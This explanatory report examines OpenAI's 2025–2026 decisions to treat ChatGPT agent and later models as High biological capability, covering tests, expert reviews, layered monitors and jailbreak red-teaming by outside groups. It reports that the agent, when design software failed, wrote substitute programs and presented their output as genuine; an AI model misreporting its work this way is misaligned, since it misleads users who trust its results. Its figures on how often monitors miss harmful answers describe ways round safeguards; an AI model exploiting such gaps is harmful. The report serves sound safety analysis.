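The virology result is less alarming than it sounds, because GPT-4o also beat the human average. The gaps OpenAI reported between GPT-4o and later models imply that it scored about 41 percent. If beating the human average were enough for a High rating, GPT-4o would have qualified in August 2024, when OpenAI rated it Low.

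GPT-4o was also below the median expert on protocols, and its 67 percent on tacit knowledge in September 2024 would put it between the two human scores for that test. That figure may overstate its ability, because OpenAI took the model's most common answer from 32 attempts. Even so, a model that OpenAI rated Low and one that it treated as High can fall on the same side of every human score in the table. Later models got more questions right, but these comparisons with experts don't explain why the designation changed in July 2025.

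On another set of long questions, ChatGPT agent scored above 20 percent at all five stages, from ideation to release. Helpful-only o3 had already done so, and OpenAI had warned in April that the test was close to saturation, meaning it could no longer distinguish well between strong models. Signature Science again found that ChatGPT agent did not significantly help with designing new threats that were both workable and dangerous.

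### SecureBio's tests and the expert reviews

Most of the evidence that ChatGPT agent could do more than o3 came from SecureBio. Eight members of its AI group used the helpful-only version and found it about as good as o3 on tasks that required little searching. It was better at tasks that involved finding and combining several sources, an ability they thought would be particularly useful to someone with harmful intentions.

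SecureBio chose many of its questions to find out whether the agent could answer ones that o3 usually got wrong. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent failed 15 hard questions and answered 10 easier ones correctly, much as o3 did. SecureBio also tried small samples from two unpublished tests, on human pathogens and molecular biology, but the agent's behaviour seemed to change partway through. It began answering after a few seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length, and did worse than o3. These two results probably reflect the fault more than the model's ability.

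The agent did much better on World-Class Biology, a set of very difficult questions that SecureBio uses as a harmless substitute for dangerous ones. SecureBio picked ten that depended on searching the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, whereas o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

Ten questions is a small sample. If the agent had been no better than o3, and every question equally hard, it would still have got four or more right about 5 percent of the time. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually failed, which tends to exaggerate another model's advantage. But the result fits what the testers noticed elsewhere, including more accurate citations and better access to obscure publications, so the improvement in literature search is probably real. The result is much weaker evidence that the agent was better at biology in general.

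ChatGPT agent had mixed results on SecureBio's practical tasks, which were all done on a computer. It was nearly perfect at a DNA design task and partly successful at a task from the acquisition stage. When it could not get some biological design software to run, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as if it had come from the real software. This kind of error could mislead novices, who most need the agent's help and might not notice the mistake.

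OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only model. Their personal ratings of its success on the tasks they tried averaged about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. The model performed roughly like a specialist when answering questions and giving advice, but was less reliable when it had to carry out tasks itself.

The experts thought the model could significantly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They were more doubtful that it could help someone like an undergraduate who had studied some biology, who is closer to the novice described in the framework. Such a person would still need practical skills and the judgement to spot mistakes, and some of the model's errors could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a partly experienced user. The experts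 were most worried about a resourceful novice who kept going despite setbacks.

Taken literally, the reviews support a finding that the model substantially helps people with more experience than the definition requires, but they leave it uncertain whether it does the same for novices. The reviewers could also have missed some of the model's capabilities. OpenAI noted in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) that most biology experts have little experience probing AI models for weaknesses, while most people who do this professionally lack expertise in biological risk.

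### What these tests leave open

OpenAI has never published the scores that it treats internally as signs that a model may have High capability. Outsiders can see that a model scored 70 percent on a test of tacit knowledge, but not whether OpenAI would have been concerned at 65, 75 or 90. They can't infer the threshold from the human scores either, because OpenAI never said that a model would reach it by matching a median expert or a consensus of experts.

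Web access makes the scores harder to interpret, because a model that can browse may find a test's answers online and appear to have solved the problems itself. OpenAI calls this contamination. In its test of deep research on university-level hacking challenges, the success rate fell from 56.8 to 39 percent after OpenAI excluded attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions.

Some of the biology tests are more exposed to this problem than others. OpenAI and its partners kept the virology and tacit knowledge questions off the internet, so a model cannot look up the answers. The protocol questions come from a published set and are more vulnerable. Turning off web access would solve the problem but might understate the risk, because a real user could have the model search for background information. On the tacit knowledge test, browsing raised the released o3's score by 7 points even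 though the answers were not online.

OpenAI also describes its scores as a lower bound, because better prompts, more training or longer attempts might bring out abilities that its testers missed. The lower bound applies only to what a model knows and can work out, so a high score could still overstate the practical help a novice would get, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests.

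## The 2025 decision, its stated reasons and its reception

### The warning of June 2025

On 18 June 2025, a month before it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. The post contained no new test results and left o3 below the threshold. OpenAI argued that the ability to reason about biological data or guide a laboratory experiment could speed up work on drugs and vaccines, but could also help someone with little expertise recreate a known threat. That person would still need a laboratory and materials, but OpenAI wrote that those barriers "are not absolute".

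OpenAI admitted that its tests cannot definitively predict misuse in the real world, because they depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make a biological weapon. The clearest evidence of the danger would be an attack, and OpenAI did not think it "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding which safeguards were sufficient.

This is a good reason to build safeguards early, since they take time to develop and test. It is less useful for deciding which model needs them first, because the assumptions were just as hard to test in August 2024, when OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low.

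OpenAI had already tried early versions of the safeguards on o3 and other models. It said this had improved its automated systems and helped it fix problems in how staff reviewed flagged conversations. It also warned that a High rating might force it to delay a release, restrict who could use a model or switch off features, "even if it disappoints users".

Heidecke told Axios that he was more worried about people copying threats that experts already understand than about entirely new ones. He also said that OpenAI needed "near perfection" in detecting misuse. Accuracy of 99 percent would not be enough, nor would "one in 100,000 performance", by which he presumably meant one failure in 100,000 cases. Human reviewers would also need to be able to act on whatever the automated systems missed before it led to harm.

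The announcement also suited OpenAI's commercial and political interests. In the post, the company predicted that safety and security businesses would "pencil out for investors" and said it would help accelerate the field. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, told Axios that stronger models made it more important for the US to lead in building AI infrastructure. These interests don't show that the warning was insincere, and the safeguards that followed made OpenAI's product less useful to some legitimate users.

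### The reasoning of July 2025

OpenAI chose to treat ChatGPT agent as if it had reached High capability, and gave its reasons in one short paragraph of the system card. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and this one was slightly better. OpenAI added that each recent gain might look minor by itself, but that such steps together "can move the model across the High capability threshold".

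The argument addresses a real problem. A company that only asks whether each model is much more dangerous than the last could go from a harmless model to a dangerous one without ever changing its rating. But the argument does not establish where the threshold for High capability is. It would have applied almost as well to deep research in February or o3 in April, when OpenAI was already saying "on the cusp".

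The larger change was in how OpenAI handled uncertainty. In April, it classified o3 as below High without showing that the model could not help a novice. In July, it was still unsure but chose the High classification.

OpenAI's rules may also have affected the timing. They bar the company from deploying a model rated High without sufficient safeguards, so a High rating for o3 could have delayed its release. By July, OpenAI had fuller safeguards ready, and the same rating was much less likely to cause a delay. OpenAI does not give this as a reason, and the timing alone does not prove that it was one.

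Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision on social media, Fortune reported (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). He wrote that releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company could not be sure that it would enable a novice to cause biological harm. He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear or radiological ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skills. Without safeguards, he said, the agent could narrow the knowledge gap. He did not claim that it could also supply the skills, the point on which OpenAI's tests had left the most uncertainty.

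### What the designation switched on

OpenAI began with a threat model, an account of who might misuse the agent and where they would need its help. Its main concern was a novice trying to make and use a known biological threat. It also prepared for experts who might want help with known threats, although High covers only novices. OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months.

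It then sorted biological content into three categories. The model should refuse any request for help with weapons. On research that could be used for good or harm, it may answer in general terms but should not give detailed, usable instructions. The model can explain basic science freely.

Two automated monitors check every conversation with the agent, including the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answers. A fast filter picks out anything related to biology and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see the response. OpenAI also uses automated systems and human reviewers to find and ban people who seek help with biological weapons, and in extreme cases it may notify the police.

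| Safeguard | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Prompts by biosafety specialists trying to get dangerous answers | 87.9% safe responses (o4-mini: 77.9%) |
| Refusal training | Risky prompts resembling real use | 96.9% safe responses (o4-mini: 90.5%) |
| Fast filter | Content resembling ordinary use | Caught 96.0% of biology content |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult examples | Caught 83.8% of content it should block |

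These figures compare poorly with Heidecke's "near perfection". If the layers fail independently and the rates for the hardest prompts apply to the same requests, the model would answer 12.1 percent of them unsafely. The two monitors together would miss about 20 percent of those answers, so roughly 2.4 percent of the requests would succeed. The real rate for a skilled attacker could be higher, because a trick that works on the model may also work on the monitors.

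But these were some of the hardest cases OpenAI could find, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. An attacker would also need many successful answers, and each attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice. The company tested this by running two days of its testers' conversations through its enforcement process, which flagged every active tester for human review. Staff then banned their accounts. These testers may have been easier to spot than a careful criminal, because their job was to attack the model.

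OpenAI was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past the safeguards on many different requests. It hired or invited several groups to look for them:

- Sixteen people with PhDs relevant to biosafety sent in 179 sets of conversations. Sixteen of these exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The company fixed the problem in each case or decided that its policy allowed the content.
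- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent. It had access to information that ordinary users lack, including the monitors' reasoning. OpenAI said it had patched all seven and would give the institute the updated system to test again.
- FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on the agent and found three partial weaknesses. It considered the agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way, but warned that the defences relied heavily on one kind of monitoring.

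After the release, OpenAI invited selected researchers to keep looking for universal jailbreaks through a bug bounty, and a dedicated team was to fix whatever they or others found. OpenAI also planned a trusted access programme to give vetted biodefence and life sciences organisations detailed answers about research with both good and harmful uses, though the model would still refuse to help them with weapons.

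### The risks OpenAI said remained

OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after the release. It considered the risk small enough because such attacks are hard to find, users who try may lose their accounts, and OpenAI expected to learn quickly of any attacks that became public. If an attacker kept the method secret, OpenAI would have to rely on its own monitoring.

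OpenAI listed several other risks: experts disagree about which research is too dangerous to discuss, forbidden information might briefly appear on screen while the agent works, an organisation with trusted access might have poor security, and users might combine harmless-looking answers into something dangerous.

OpenAI considered the risk of combined answers low because novices had gained little in its July quizzes. The quizzes are weak support for this conclusion because each lasted an hour, while the attacker in the threat model keeps trying for weeks or months.

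OpenAI wrote much less about protecting the model from theft. Anyone who stole the model could avoid the monitors and account bans. In the system card, OpenAI listed general measures such as access restrictions and monitoring for leaks, but did not state whether they met the framework's security standard for High models. Critics noted the omission at the time and added that outsiders could hardly have checked such a claim.

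They also noted that OpenAI's case for releasing ChatGPT agent as a safe product now depended on the safeguards working. With earlier models, the company could argue that a user who got past the safeguards would still not get enough help to matter, but it could no longer rely on that argument.

### How outsiders reacted

The warmest response came from Teran of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, she praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and held up its detailed system card and outside testing as a model for other developers. But she also asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access, and how quickly it could stop someone who was misusing the agent.

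Teran also wrote that OpenAI had focused on detecting long-term patterns of misuse instead of trying to block every dangerous question. According to the system card, however, OpenAI's main defence was to block dangerous answers one at a time, with the search for suspicious users as a backup.

Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI policy, took the designation as a sign that AI systems might now pose a serious biological risk without safeguards. It credited OpenAI for its precautions but objected that the public was "relying on the good graces of AI companies" to take them. A week earlier, Elon Musk's xAI had released its model Grok 4 without publishing safety information, and testers had since found that it would give instructions for making chemical weapons. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities,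 even if it had not published the results.

The comparison with xAI supports Transformer's point about voluntary precautions. One company's safeguards do little to stop an attacker who can use another company's model, and OpenAI had conceded in June that not every developer would take the same care. Transformer was more optimistic about UK AISI's work, which it believed was the first time a government body had directly made a model safer.

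Some news coverage made OpenAI's precautionary High rating sound like a finding. The full headline of Nolan's article said OpenAI had warned that the agent "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development", and the article took the rating to mean that the model could meaningfully help novices. It reported further down that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence of this. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) gave designing a virus as an example of the danger, although the High rating concerns known threats.

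Barak wrote that "some might think that biorisk is not real" because models only provide what people could find with a search engine. He said this "may have been true in 2024" but is "definitely not true today". The expert reviews of ChatGPT agent partly support him, but a model can be more useful than a search engine without helping a novice enough to meet the definition of High.

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had already taken such a step in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of precautions than it had used for any earlier model (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding*). According to Axios, Anthropic cited the risk that the model could help spread biological and nuclear threats.

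### From precaution to "determined"

Within three weeks, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated 7 August, also treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5, as High and repeated that the company had no "definitive evidence". OpenAI had trained earlier models to either answer or refuse risky questions, which works badly in biology because a general answer may be safe when a detailed one is not. It trained GPT-5 instead to give as much help as it safely could.

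By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was applying the High rating to its ordinary products too. In July, it said it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including the cheapest. In August, it did the same for new versions of two of them released for everyday chats, including a new default model for free ChatGPT users. Millions of people could therefore use models that OpenAI would not consider safe to release without safeguards.

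OpenAI's safeguards sometimes compared poorly with those of other companies. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the largest of the three models refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99 percent of harmless ones. The best models refused more than 90 percent of the high-risk prompts. SecureBio tested OpenAI's model before its release, so the public version may have done better.

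OpenAI also expanded the idea of trusted access into a biodefence programme. In April 2026, it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, and in May it announced Rosalind Biodefense, which helps trusted developers build tools for biodefence and pandemic preparedness. An action plan followed in June. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argued that the best way to strengthen biological security is to give responsible defenders advanced AI while developing safeguards for its use.

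The latest version, GPT-Rosalind-6, came out on 30 October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it is the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, with no extra training, but it refuses fewer biology questions. Only OpenAI-approved organisations can use it. Government bodies have separate access, but only for approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence.

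Refusals can lower a model's score on a test of knowledge about biological risks, even when the model knows the answers. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 percent of the questions and got 63.3 percent right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent and got 78.3 percent right. To account for this, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. This raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score to 85 percent, above the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as an indication of High capability on this test. With the same adjustment, GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the High thresholds on three of four tests.

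OpenAI gave no such thresholds for ChatGPT agent, so outsiders can now see more of the basis for a rating. The evidence also looks stronger than in July 2025, when the agent scored below 80 percent on a tacit knowledge test that OpenAI made with the same partner, Gryphon Scientific. But on the knowledge test, GPT-Rosalind-6 passes only if refusals count as correct answers. According to Infobae, OpenAI also cautioned that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully assess a model's capacity to cause biological harm.

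OpenAI had changed the wording of the rating by the time of its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, dated 17 November 2026. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI writes that it "determined" that both GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. The rating no longer comes with the statement that OpenAI lacks definitive evidence. The firmer wording does not necessarily mean that anyone has shown novices succeeding with the models' help, since the framework lets OpenAI decide that a model meets the threshold from tests of the model alone.

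OpenAI now runs separate tests for High and Critical capability. thezvi noted that the GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse than their predecessors on the tests for High and made a little progress on those for Critical. He doubted they deserved a Critical rating in biology, but was "not so confident that they don't".
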